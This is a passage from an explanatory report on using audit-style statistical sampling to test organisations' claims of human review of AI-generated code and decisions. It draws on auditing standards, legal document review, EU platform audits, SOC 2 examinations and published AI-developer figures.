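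AI systems are also getting better at finding faults in code. A post by the researchers behind *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports overall detection and repair rates of about 50% for a model tested in October 2024 and about 75–80% for those tested in September 2025. But the researchers had identified the security flaws with conventional scanning software, so the test did not include flaws that the scanners could not detect.

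When people act on an AI checker's warnings, errors can get through because the AI misses them or because people fail to correct the ones it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for a US food-assistance programme. Its main assumptions are that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, and that one flag in five is false. Under the first two assumptions, the programme would correct 64% of the detectable errors.

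The imaginary company can make a similar estimate. Suppose that an AI checker reads all 40,000 changes and flags 71% of the 1,000 faulty ones, that people fix 80% of the real faults it flags, and that people who review a change without a warning catch half of its faults.

| Arrangement | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| People review every change, without the AI checker | 500 |
| The AI checker reads every change, and people read only those it flags | 432 |
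| The AI checker reads every change, and people read all of them | 287 |

If one flag in five is false, people in the second arrangement read only about 890 changes instead of 40,000, and slightly fewer faults get through. But human review coverage would fall from 100% to about 2%, so a company that cared only about its published coverage would have a reason to reject the better arrangement.

The third arrangement stops the most faults because people also look at changes the checker passed. The food-assistance simulation has a similar result. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 27. The figure of 287 is probably too low because it assumes that people are just as good at finding the faults the checker missed.

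Reviewers may be much worse at finding omissions than explicit mistakes. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were pieces of information deleted from a paper. Virk and Liu's participants also overlooked missing elements more often than explicit mistakes, and *For the record* reports the same difficulty with medical notes. In code, the equivalent might be a password page that never limits the number of attempts, even though every line on it is correct.

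Auditors look for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. Similarly, a reviewer can start from a list of the change's requirements and look for the code that meets each one. Of the 32 practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 used the displayed AI prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The prompt helps only with requirements its author thought of, and none of the 14 developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* had mentioned security in their prompts.

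## Drawing the sample and projecting the result

An outsider tests 60 code changes to draw a conclusion about tens of thousands of others. Whether the sample supports that conclusion depends on how they picked the 60 and how many failures they found.

### Random, systematic and haphazard selection

ISA 530 describes three main ways to select a sample. In *random selection*, the auditor numbers the items and uses a random number generator to choose among them. In *systematic selection*, the auditor takes items at a fixed interval. To pick 200 of 40,000 changes, an outsider would start at a random change among the first 200 and take every 200th change after it. In *haphazard selection*, the auditor follows no structured technique but tries to avoid conscious bias.

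Systematic selection can fail when the interval matches a pattern in the list. Someone who reads an agent's work from every seventh day might see only work from Mondays, when the most experienced reviewer is on duty. IAASA tells auditors to check for such patterns. The PCAOB also accepts systematic samples with several random starting points, which would include other days of the week.

Haphazard selection is riskier because people have biases they don't notice. An outsider scrolling through the list may skip a change to 80 files because checking it would take all afternoon, and the company's reviewers may have skimmed it for the same reason. IAASA's text warns against avoiding items that are hard to locate, or always choosing the first or last entries on a page.

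Under ISA 530, sampling is *statistical* only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. All other sampling is non-statistical, however large the sample. The PCAOB accepts both kinds, noting that statistical sampling costs more in training and design but lets the auditor quantify sampling risk. It expects a non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger, so using judgement does not justify testing fewer items. A company that publishes a percentage based on a sample should use statistical sampling, because readers need to know how far off the figure could be.

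*FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*, a summary by the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, reports that the UK regulator found audit teams frequently used haphazard instead of random selection, which may have biased their samples. The regulator recommends random selection. In *audit sampling and how to improve it*, ICAEW, the equivalent body for England and Wales, asks whether the audit file makes clear how each item had an equal chance of selection.

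### How large audit firms set sample sizes

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed sampling experts at the four largest audit firms and two other international firms. To set the sample size for a test of controls, these firms typically plan for no deviations and choose a confidence level of 90% to 95% and a tolerable deviation rate of 5% to 10%. These choices lead to samples of 22 to 59 items.

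The six firms were evenly divided between statistical and non-statistical sampling. Five allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, but only one of them required a larger sample to compensate.

The firms also disagreed about what to do after finding a deviation. Two said a team could double the sample and still rely on the control if it found no more deviations. Another typically does not extend the sample, because it would expect to find more deviations.

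The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator, reviewed the methods of seven large firms in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023). Most of the firms start from the AICPA's sampling guide. The confidence they require before accepting an account balance ranges from 90–95% for a significant risk to 33–50% for a low one. Part of that confidence can come from other audit work, which allows a smaller sample. But audit teams rarely explained why they thought their other work provided that confidence, and some tested too few items as a result. The FRC expected its review to be particularly useful to smaller firms, where its inspectors had repeatedly found problems with sampling.

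An outsider who tests a review claim usually has little other evidence, so they should require a high confidence level from the sample itself.

### What a sample with no failures shows

The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. If an auditor tests 60 items and finds no deviations, the auditor may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate is above 5%. If the auditor finds two or more, that risk may be unacceptably high.

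Suppose that 5% of the changes marked as reviewed were not really reviewed. A change picked at random then has a 95% chance of passing the test, and the chance that all 60 pass is 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%. A sample with no failures would therefore be surprising if the true rate were 5% or more.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for any sample without failures. The limit is the failure rate p at which a sample of n items would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures:

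(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 items, the limit is 4.9%. The 95% confidence level means that if the outsider repeated the exercise many times, the limit would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the samples.

Two deviations in 60 is a rate of 3.3%, which is below the tolerable rate of 5%, but it is weak evidence that the true rate is also below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, an auditor would still find two or fewer deviations 42% of the time. With two deviations, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is 10.1%. The PCAOB does not say what to conclude from a single deviation, but the upper limit is then 7.7%, which is still above the tolerable rate.

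Doubling the sample after one deviation adds some risk, because it gives a poor control a second chance to pass. Suppose the auditor accepts a control if all of the first 60 items pass, or if one fails and the next 60 all pass. The chance of accepting a control that fails 5% of the time rises from 4.6% to 5.3%. That increase is small, but an auditor who keeps extending the sample until the result looks good will accept many more poor controls.

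### Rare and severe failures

The sample has to be much larger to support a lower limit. The table shows how many items an outsider would have to test without finding a failure, and how long this would take at ten minutes per item.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Items to test, with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
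| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items sampled. These figures assume the outsider recognises every failure in the sample. If the outsider noticed only half, the samples would need to be about twice as large.

A sample of 60 is enough for a control with a tolerable rate of 5%, but some AI failures are so serious that a rate of one in 10,000 would be too high. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 40,000 runs in a quarter and delete a customer's data in four of them. A random sample of 299 runs would contain none of the four about 97% of the time. The company could truthfully report that it tested 299 runs and found no serious failures, but that result would be consistent with nearly 400 such failures in the quarter.

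Ordinary random sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. The company can do better if it can identify in advance which runs could cause one. If only 500 runs had permission to delete customer data, people could examine all 500, which would remove the sampling risk for that kind of failure.

Researchers are also developing methods that need fewer labels (judgements about whether an output failed). *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated how often language models fail at short coding tasks. With a single batch of 1,024 labelled outputs, its estimates stayed close to direct counts down to failure rates of a few in 100,000. When the researchers used the same number of labels for ordinary sampling, they found no failures for most of the rates they were trying to estimate. The method generates new outputs from the models, so an outsider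 with only a list of finished work could not use it.

### Why "we review 5% of outputs" is neither good nor bad

The size of the population hardly affects these limits, because each random pick has the same chance of finding a failure whether the list has 40,000 entries or 4 million. With 60 items sampled and no failures found, the upper limit is 4.9% for both lists and about 4.5% for a list of only 400.

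Population size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the population. To show that fewer than 0.01% of 40,000 changes are faulty, an outsider would need to test about 21,000 of them, still more than half, instead of the 29,956 in the table.

A statement such as "we review 5% of our AI's outputs" means little without the total number of outputs. For a company with 400 outputs, 5% is 20, and 20 outputs without a failure support an upper limit of about 14% on the failure rate. For a company with 40,000 outputs, 5% is 2,000, and 2,000 without a failure support a limit of 0.15%.

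Even these limits hold only if the company picks the outputs at random. Suppose it reviews a random sample of 2,000 of its 40,000 changes. It gets a precise estimate of the fault rate in all 40,000, but reviewers will see only about 5% of the faulty changes, and the rest will reach customers unreviewed.

If an AI checker picks the 2,000 most suspicious changes instead, reviewers will probably stop many more faults, but the company can't project the fault rate in those changes to the rest, because the checker picked them for being unusual. If engineers choose which of their own changes to submit, reviewers may not stop many faults or learn the overall fault rate.

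The company could review the 1,700 most suspicious changes and 300 picked at random from the other 38,300. If the random 300 contained no faults, the company could conclude that the fault rate among those 38,300 was below 1%. It should report the results for the two groups separately.

### From 60 changes to the whole company

Auditors project errors by scaling them up. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in the 50 items tested. The projected overstatement for the population is 20 times as large, or $60,000.

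The projection is a best estimate, so the auditor also has to allow for sampling risk. In a PCAOB example, the tolerable misstatement for an account is $50,000. If the projected misstatement is $10,000, the risk that the true misstatement exceeds $50,000 may be acceptably low, but if the projection is close to $50,000, that risk may be too high.

The imaginary company's code system marks 38,000 of 40,000 changes as reviewed. Suppose an outsider picks 60 of the 38,000 at random and finds that all 60 meet the definition of a review. At 95% confidence, no more than 4.9% of the marks are false, so people reviewed at least about 36,150 changes, or 90% of the 40,000 listed. If the company also has 10,000 unlisted changes that nobody reviewed, those 36,150 are only 72% of the full population of 50,000.

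| Marked changes tested | Failures found | Minimum truly reviewed | Share of the listing | Share of the population if nobody reviewed the unlisted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 36,150 | 90% | 72% |
| 60 | 1 | 35,100 | 88% | 70% |
| 60 | 2 | 34,150 | 85% | 68% |
| 299 | 0 | 37,620 | 94% | 75% |
| All 38,000 | 0 | 38,000 | 95% | 76% |

The company published a figure of 95%. After a successful test of 60 changes, it could say with 95% confidence that people reviewed at least 90% of the changes on its list. Testing all 38,000 listed changes would raise this minimum by five percentage points. Finding the 10,000 missing changes and showing that people had reviewed them would raise the figure in the last column from 72% to 92%. The outsider should therefore look for missing changes before enlarging the sample.

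These minimums hold only if the outsider selects individual changes at random from the whole list. They would be lower if all 60 changes came from a few reviewers.

### Who picks the items

On 29 September 2022, the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sanctioned the Chinese affiliate of the audit firm Deloitte. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Certified Public Accountants, LLP* (2022), staff on some audits had asked clients to choose which transactions the auditors would test.

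In one audit, a member of the audit firm's staff sent the client a blank spreadsheet and asked it to pick a sample of bank transactions above 5 million yuan. The client chose 15, and the firm included them in its final audit papers. The papers contained no evidence that anyone at the firm had checked the transactions' supporting documents. In at least one other instance, records for a selected item were missing, and the firm let the client substitute other items.

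The SEC called the practice "fundamentally flawed" because a client could choose only transactions it knew had support. If a fifth of the large transactions lacked support, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them only 3.5% of the time, but a client that knew which ones they were could always leave them out.

The firm's own investigation found these selection problems, or a related practice of asking clients to fill in the auditors' test papers, in 12 audits. Nine were audits of Chinese operations for Deloitte's US firm, and three were of foreign companies that file accounts with the SEC. Staff blamed tight deadlines and understaffing. The firm agreed to pay $20 million without admitting or denying the findings. When it repeated the deficient tests properly, it found no material errors, so the clients' accounts may have been sound, although the original samples could not have shown this.

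A company that reports on its own AI review is in the same position as those clients if it chooses which examples outsiders see. To prevent this, the outsider should first get a fixed copy of the listing, then draw the random numbers themselves, and only then ask for the review records. They should do this only after the reviews are finished, because engineers who know which changes an outsider will examine may review those more carefully.

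The company may worry that the outsider will pick changes that make it look bad. To address this, the two can agree in advance to take the *seed*, the number that starts a random number generator, from a public source such as a future lottery draw. Anyone with the listing, the seed and the program could then reproduce the selection.

### When the AI system changes partway through

A sample can support a conclusion only about work produced under the same conditions as the sampled work. Suppose the imaginary company replaces its AI model with a new version on 1 September. Of the quarter's 40,000 changes, 25,000 come from the old version and 15,000 from the new one. In late August, an outsider tests 300 changes and finds no faults. This supports an upper limit of 1% on the fault rate of the old version's work. It provides no direct evidence about the new version's work, because none of those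 changes could have been in the sample.

Testing more of the old version's work would not help. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with a program that classifies pictures of clothes. The researchers wanted to know how often it would misclassify pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Given their assumption about how much upright and rotated pictures could differ, they could reach the precision they wanted by labelling some of each, but not by labelling only upright pictures, however many they used.

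If the outsider instead drew 300 changes at random from the whole quarter, about 112 of them would come from the new version. If none of those were faulty, the upper limit for the new version would be 2.6%. To support a limit of 1% for the new version alone, the outsider would have to test 299 of its changes.

A new model version may also affect how well people review its output. If it writes longer changes, engineers may stop opening every file, and an earlier test of the review control would no longer apply. The company should therefore publish the dates when it changed models, so that readers can tell which results still describe the system in use.

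### Combining AI labels with a human-checked sample

Human labels are expensive, while an AI system can label every item cheaply but makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The company has an AI system label everything, has people label a random sample, and uses the differences between them to correct the AI's overall figure. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a simple form of the calculation:

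Estimate = average AI label for all items + average of (human label − AI label) in the sample

Suppose an AI checker flags 890 of the 40,000 changes as faulty, or 2.2%. People then examine 1,000 changes picked at random. They find that 25 are faulty, and that the checker missed seven of these and wrongly flagged four others, so its count for the sample is three too low, or 0.3% of 1,000. Adding this to 2.2% gives an estimate of 2.5%, or about 1,000 faulty changes.

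The human sample alone also gives 2.5%, but less precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 3.5%, while the combined interval runs from about 1.9% to 3.2%. People would have to examine about 2,200 changes to match the combined estimate's precision without the AI checker. The combined estimate varies less because chance affects only the correction, and people and the checker disagreed about only 11 of the 1,000 changes.

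The correction works even if the AI labels are biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the AI labels by an adjustable weight. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human sample alone. However, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that uninformative AI labels do not reduce the number of human labels needed. It also warns that researchers who treat AI labels as true will plan samples that are too small.

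The method corrects AI labels only to match human labels, so the estimate leaves out any kind of fault that both people and the AI checker overlook.

### Why the human sample must be random

The correction assumes that the AI system makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled items as on the rest. Song and colleagues therefore require both groups to come from the same population, with the labelled items chosen at random. Suppose the company's labelled items were all changes that engineers had sent for a second opinion. The checker might do much worse on those difficult changes than on ordinary ones, which would make the correction too large. When an item's chance of being labelled depended on the answer itself, every method Song and colleagues tested was biased, including one that used only the human labels.

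The AI labeller should not be trained on the same items that people use to correct it. It would look more accurate on those items than on new ones, so the interval would be too narrow. The company should set aside a fresh random sample for the correction.

Some newer methods let the chance of selection vary, as long as it is known. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is more likely to send an item to a person when the human answer is hard to predict. Every item has at least a minimum chance of selection, and items with a lower chance count for more in the estimate. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

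With this method, people can also check the result after every label and stop once it is precise enough, without weakening the stated confidence level. An ordinary confidence interval loses that guarantee if people decide when to stop by looking at the results. But Gao and colleagues assume that the items all come from an unchanging source, so a company that changes its AI model would have to start again.

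The AI labeller can change too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calls for testing the labelling model against a trusted set of labels at every update, because the models it compared differed widely in the share of violations they found.

### Finding hate crimes among 1.46 million police reports

*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson, 2025) uses AI predictions to estimate how many of the roughly 1.46 million police reports filed in Sweden in 2022 described hate crimes, which are rare. Official experts had read only the reports that police officers had flagged, so nobody knew how many hate crime reports the officers had missed.

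The researchers trained a language model on earlier reports and used it to estimate the probability that each 2022 report described a hate crime. They then drew 200 reports, with each report's chance of selection proportional to that probability. One of the researchers read the 200. To estimate the total, they gave less weight to reports that had been more likely to be selected. The estimate was 6,051 hate crimes, with a 95% interval from 4,955 to 7,147. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports to be as precise, and with only 200 it would probably have included at most one hate crime.

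By this estimate, the police had failed to flag between 2,260 and 4,452 hate crimes. A company that reviews only the AI outputs its software flags could similarly miss outputs that should have been flagged, and its review results would not show how many.

The method depends on a good classifier, and the researchers had more than 100,000 expert-labelled reports to build one with. Few companies have that many labelled examples of their AI's serious failures.

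Even when a classifier is good, a small sample of the items it passes can miss many errors. In a second approach, Waldetoft and colleagues divided the reports into those the model classified as hate crimes and those it did not, and read 100 from each group. They found no hate crimes in the second group, so they estimated the total at only 4,618. The standard error was less than half that of the first approach, which made the estimate look more precise. But the second group contained more than 1.4 million reports, and a sample of 100 could easily miss a thousand hate crimes among them.

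## Where machine decisions are already sampled: legal document review, online moderation and software changes

Lawyers in many large US lawsuits face the same problem as the Swedish researchers. Software sorts a huge number of documents, people read only some of them, and someone must estimate how many important ones are among the rest. Auditors of online platforms and accountants who examine software companies have similar problems, and all three groups already use samples.

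### Documents that nobody reads in a lawsuit

In US civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. A large company may hold millions of emails and files, so its lawyers often use *technology-assisted review* (TAR). Typically, people label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from those labels, and nobody reads the documents it rates least likely to be relevant. The opponent cannot see these documents and may suspect that some are relevant.

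Gilbert (2018), a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, set out a way to test this in an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about alleged price-fixing by chicken producers. According to CloudNine, a legal technology company, Gilbert had appointed Maura Grossman, a noted expert in technology-assisted review (TAR), to help settle disputes about electronic documents, and the two issued the order together.

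In legal document review, the population is every document left for review after the parties have applied keywords and other filters, and the sampling unit is one document. The parties remove exact duplicates first, and an attachment to a relevant email counts as relevant only if it is relevant in its own right. The equivalent of an audit deviation is a relevant document that the review missed.

The sampling test assumes that the collection is complete. Other parts of the order help establish this by requiring each side to disclose any extra filters it uses and list files it could not process, such as encrypted ones. But if a keyword filter removes a relevant email before the review begins, no sample from the collection can reveal it.

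When the review is nearly finished, the side that holds the documents draws three random samples.

| Group | Documents sampled |
|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as relevant | 500 |
| Documents a person marked as irrelevant | 500 |
| Documents the software excluded from human review | 2,000 |

If people review everything without TAR, the second sample grows to 2,500 and there is no third, so the total sample size is the same as in a review with TAR.

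The side that holds the documents then mixes all 3,000 together, and a lawyer who knows the case judges each one without seeing which group it came from or any earlier decision about it. A lawyer who knew that the software had discarded a document might be more likely to agree with that decision.

This lawyer can work for the side under test and may have taken part in the original review. To compensate, Gilbert requires that side to give its opponent a table of all 3,000 judgements and a copy of every relevant document the review had missed, except those protected by legal privilege. The opponent can then see how serious the misses were, but it cannot check the lawyer's judgements that documents were irrelevant, because it does not receive those documents.

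### Recall and the elusion test

*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Lawyers call a sample of the discarded documents an *elusion test*, and the share of those documents that are relevant is the *elusion rate*. Gilbert's order requires such a sample without using the term.

Suppose a company has a million documents and the samples give the following results.

| Group | Size of group | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
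|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Marked as irrelevant by a person | 100,000 | 10 of 500 | 2,000 |
| Discarded by the software | 800,000 | 50 of 2,000 | 20,000 |

The review found about 90,000 of 112,000 relevant documents, so recall is about 80%. The elusion rate is 50 in 2,000, or 2.5%.

A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. Suppose the review had identified only 10,000 documents as relevant, 9,000 of them correctly, and the other two groups were unchanged. The elusion rate would still be 2.5%, but the review would have found only 9,000 of 31,000 relevant documents, a recall of 29%. A company that reports only the elusion rate can make a poor search look good, especially when relevant documents are rare.

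The discarded group gets the largest sample because a small change in its elusion rate has a large effect on estimated recall. With 50 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000, the 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 1.9% to 3.3%. If the other two estimates are exact, recall is between 76% and 84%. A sample of 500 with the same rate would widen the recall range to 71% to 87%.

Gilbert treats a recall of roughly 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as a pass mark. A review with lower recall may be adequate if the missed documents add little, and one with higher recall may be inadequate if the missed documents are important. If the samples show that many important documents remain, the review continues and the party holding the documents may have to repeat the test.

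This standard would be far too lenient for some AI work. Missing a fifth of the relevant emails may matter little when the rest contain the same information, but a company that misses a fifth of the serious faults in its AI-written code can't assume that finding the others makes up for it.

### The rules for auditing online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. KPMG counted 23 platforms and two search engines subject to this requirement in 2025. They must also publish reports on how they moderate content, including how they use automated tools and how often those tools may be wrong.

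TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content before any person had reviewed it, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If both percentages apply to the 112 million items, the systems made about 105 million removals, of which about 2.5 million were wrong.

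An auditor would need to know how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If it checked only decisions that users appealed, the 97.6% would not apply to the rest, because users may be more likely to appeal a wrong decision. The auditor would also need to check for changes in the population, since the 112 million include comments for the first time.

Even a perfect test of removals would miss harmful posts that the software left up. Finding those requires an elusion test, in which people examine a random sample of the posts that no system or person removed.

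*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits. Under Article 12, the auditor chooses the sample size and method without interference from the platform. That would rule out the practice at Deloitte's Chinese affiliate, where clients picked their own transactions for the sample. The sample must be representative, and where appropriate the auditor must consider the whole audited period, changes to the service, and groups such as children. The audit report must justify the sample size and selection method.

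According to an introductory paragraph to the regulation, auditors should minimise sampling risk. They could sample from the different groups that personalisation creates, or state a margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

Unlike the explanatory material to ISA 530, Article 12 does not expressly require evidence that the list from which a sample is drawn is complete. Two other European Commission rules partly fill this gap. Article 11 requires relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, and Article 10(6) requires the auditor to assess whether the figures a platform publishes contain a material error or omission that could mislead readers. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with enough confidence must explain why.

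### What platform auditors found

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19 audit reports, which appeared in late 2024. Auditors found that 12 of the 19 services fully complied with the basic duty to publish a moderation report, three complied partly and three did not comply. LinkedIn's auditor could not reach a conclusion.

At the retailer Zalando, the auditor applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got figures that differed from the published ones. At Booking.com, the records were too poor for the auditor to rely on the company's controls, and the published report gave wrong totals for government orders about illegal products.

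LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems and processes behind its report, and the systems were so complex that the auditor could not design another way to check the figures. This is an extreme case of the completeness problem, because an auditor who does not know which systems hold the decisions cannot tell whether a list from one of them is complete.

Deloitte audited all three companies and only one other service in the group, Microsoft's search engine Bing. The pattern may therefore be due as much to how Deloitte tested the figures as to the companies themselves. A service with a clean result from another firm does not necessarily have better records.

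Auditors could have compared the published totals with the public EU database to which platforms send the reasons for their moderation decisions, but Zornetta found that few did so systematically. The comparison could reveal decisions that a platform sent to the database but left out of its report. It would probably miss decisions absent from the platform's own systems, because the platform supplies both sets of figures.

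According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, all but two of the second-round reports appeared in late November and early December 2025. One of them, BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers the social network X from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025.

BDO concluded that X had complied with the duty to publish a moderation report. Of the 11 steps it lists for this conclusion, one was to make enquiries at X, and the other ten were to inspect X's website or the published report for the required information. For example, BDO confirmed that X had published the number of notices it processed automatically. None of the steps compares a published number with X's own records or describes a sample of moderation decisions.

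The steps also do not mention error rates for X's automated tools, although the legal requirement that BDO quotes above them includes those rates. A different firm, FTI Consulting, had found X non-compliant the year before, partly because X's report omitted the error rates.

BDO's appendix on its tests and sampling methods describes enquiry, observation and inspection, and defines the purpose of substantive testing as verifying that transparency reports are accurate and complete. It gives no sample sizes or selection method. BDO also recorded no changes to the audited systems in just over ten months, which would be unusual for a large online service.

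BDO's overall opinion on X was negative because it gave no conclusion on ten provisions of the DSA, including two on how platforms handle notices of illegal content. The European Commission was investigating X under those ten provisions, and BDO could not get enough information about the reasons for the investigations. Missing moderation data was not the cause. BDO stated that the overall result would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". For another 14 provisions, nothing relevant had happened during the period, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes.

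The audit report that Google (2025) published on its app store also has a negative overall opinion, in this case because the audit firm EY found material non-compliance with some requirements. EY examined certain aspects of the store's algorithms but expressly gave no assurance about their design, operation or monitoring. This limits the population the opinion covers, but a reader who knew only that an independent firm had audited the service might assume that the firm had tested how well its automated decisions work.

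Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found large differences in method. To make auditors less reliant on platforms' records, they propose that auditors also create simulated user accounts and record how the platforms' algorithms respond.

A study of TikTok shows why simulated accounts could help auditors. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have accepted a false record. However, simulated accounts are not a random sample of real accounts, so the auditor cannot project their results to all users.

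### Software changes in SOC 2 examinations

A company that stores or processes data for other businesses can hire an accountant to examine its controls under SOC 2, a framework from the AICPA. The company gives the report to its customers, who might otherwise want to send their own auditors. In a "type 2" examination, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The accountant follows the AICPA's attestation standards, which EY also used for the audit that Google published.

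One of the AICPA's criteria is that the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its software. To test this control, the accountant needs a list of the changes made during the period.

As with shipments and bills, the accountant should start from what happened, which here is the record of software changes that the company put into use. Many companies also keep a ticket for each planned change, with a description and the approver's name. Tickets are convenient to sample because much of the evidence is already attached, but an engineer who skips the approval may also skip the ticket, and then a sample of tickets cannot reveal the unapproved change.

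Suppose a company deployed 5,000 changes in a year, of which 4,800 have an approved ticket and 200 have no ticket. An accountant who samples 60 tickets, or even examines all 4,800, will find no deviations. An accountant who samples 60 deployed changes has a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 200. Matching the complete list of deployed changes against the complete list of tickets would find all 200.

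A company may deploy 15 changes as one release. If its policy requires approval of each change, the sampling unit is the change, so the accountant should break each release into its changes before sampling.

A deployment log can be incomplete too. Some engineers may be able to edit a live server or database directly, and a configuration switch can turn on a new feature without a deployment. The accountant should therefore find out which user accounts can bypass the deployment tool and review their activity.

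The AICPA's criterion applies to changes, whoever or whatever wrote them, so an AI agent's change needs approval like any other. But checking that the author and the approver are different can fail if the agent has its own account, because the system records the agent as the author. The engineer who instructed the agent can then approve the change, and the record shows two names although only one person was involved. The accountant needs to know who started the agent as well as which account submitted the change. They should also check whether any agent's account has permission to approve or deploy changes.

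Auditors can often test an automated control, such as a setting that blocks unapproved merges, on only a few items, because ordinary software applies the same rule every time unless somebody changes it. But an AI system that reads changes and decides which ones are safe may accept one faulty change and reject another that is nearly identical, so auditors have to sample its decisions as they would a person's.

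A SOC 2 report describes the accountant's tests and any deviations. It normally gives the number of items tested and the number that failed if there were deviations, but may omit the sample size if there were none. Readers then cannot tell whether a clean result came from testing five software changes or 60.

### What carries over to AI work

| | Legal document review | DSA audits | SOC 2 examinations |
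|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Documents left after filtering | Moderation decisions in the audited period | Changes put into use during the period |
| Evidence of completeness | Lists of filters and unreadable files | Internal data and, rarely, the public database | Deployment log and a check for ways around it |
| Sampling unit | One document | One decision or notice | One change |
| Failure | A relevant document that the review missed | A wrong or missing figure | A change without the required approval |
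| Who selects | The side that holds the documents, at random | The auditor | The accountant |
| Who uses the results | The opponent and the court | The Commission and the public | Customers |

In each case, someone outside the organisation has a reason to look for failures and some power to act on them. The weakest point in all three is the completeness of the population. The legal test assumes it, LinkedIn's auditor could not establish it, and an accountant who starts from tickets can miss the changes that matter, those made without a ticket.

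Of the three, only the legal test estimates how much the whole process missed, so it is the most useful model for AI work. The imaginary company could apply it when people read only the changes that an AI checker flags. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the company's 40,000 changes are faulty. The checker flags about 890 changes, 710 of them faulty, and people fix 568 of those.

An outsider would look for the remaining faults among the flagged changes that were left as they were and among the changes that were never flagged. An expert could examine all of the first group, about 320 changes, and would find 142 faults. The second group has 39,110 changes. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 15 faults, which projects to about 290 across the group. Recall for the whole arrangement is 568 out of about 1,000 faults, or 57%.

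The elusion rate is only 0.74%, so the company could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of the changes its AI checker passed were sound. Customers would learn more from the recall of 57%. Finding 15 faults in a sample of 2,000 changes is consistent with anything from about 180 to 480 faults in the unflagged group, so recall could be as low as 48% or as high as 64%. An expert would need about 330 hours to review the sample at ten minutes per change.

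The blind second review would also help a company that has people review every change. An expert could judge a random mix of approved and rejected changes without seeing the earlier decisions. This would measure how many faults the reviewers catch, and the company would not need to plant faults to do it. The company would have to keep the version of each change that the reviewer saw, since the author will have repaired the rejected ones. The estimate will be too high if the faults that reviewers missed are also harder for the expert to see.

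The documents in a lawsuit are easier to sample than AI work because they already exist and stay the same while lawyers test the review. An AI system produces new work every day, and the company may replace the system at any time. Errors in document review are also easier to correct, since a missed document can usually be handed over later. A faulty code change or an agent's mistaken deletion may affect customers for months before a sample reveals it, so the company would need to draw small samples every week instead of one large sample at the end.

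## What organisations now report about human review of their AI work

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures about how people supervise AI work inside their companies. AI developers choose for themselves what to count and how to define it, whereas a judge set the sampling test in the chicken litigation and EU law sets rules for platform audits.

Google said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, lists as a finding that "humans remain involved" in AI research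 and development, although some parts of it are becoming automated.

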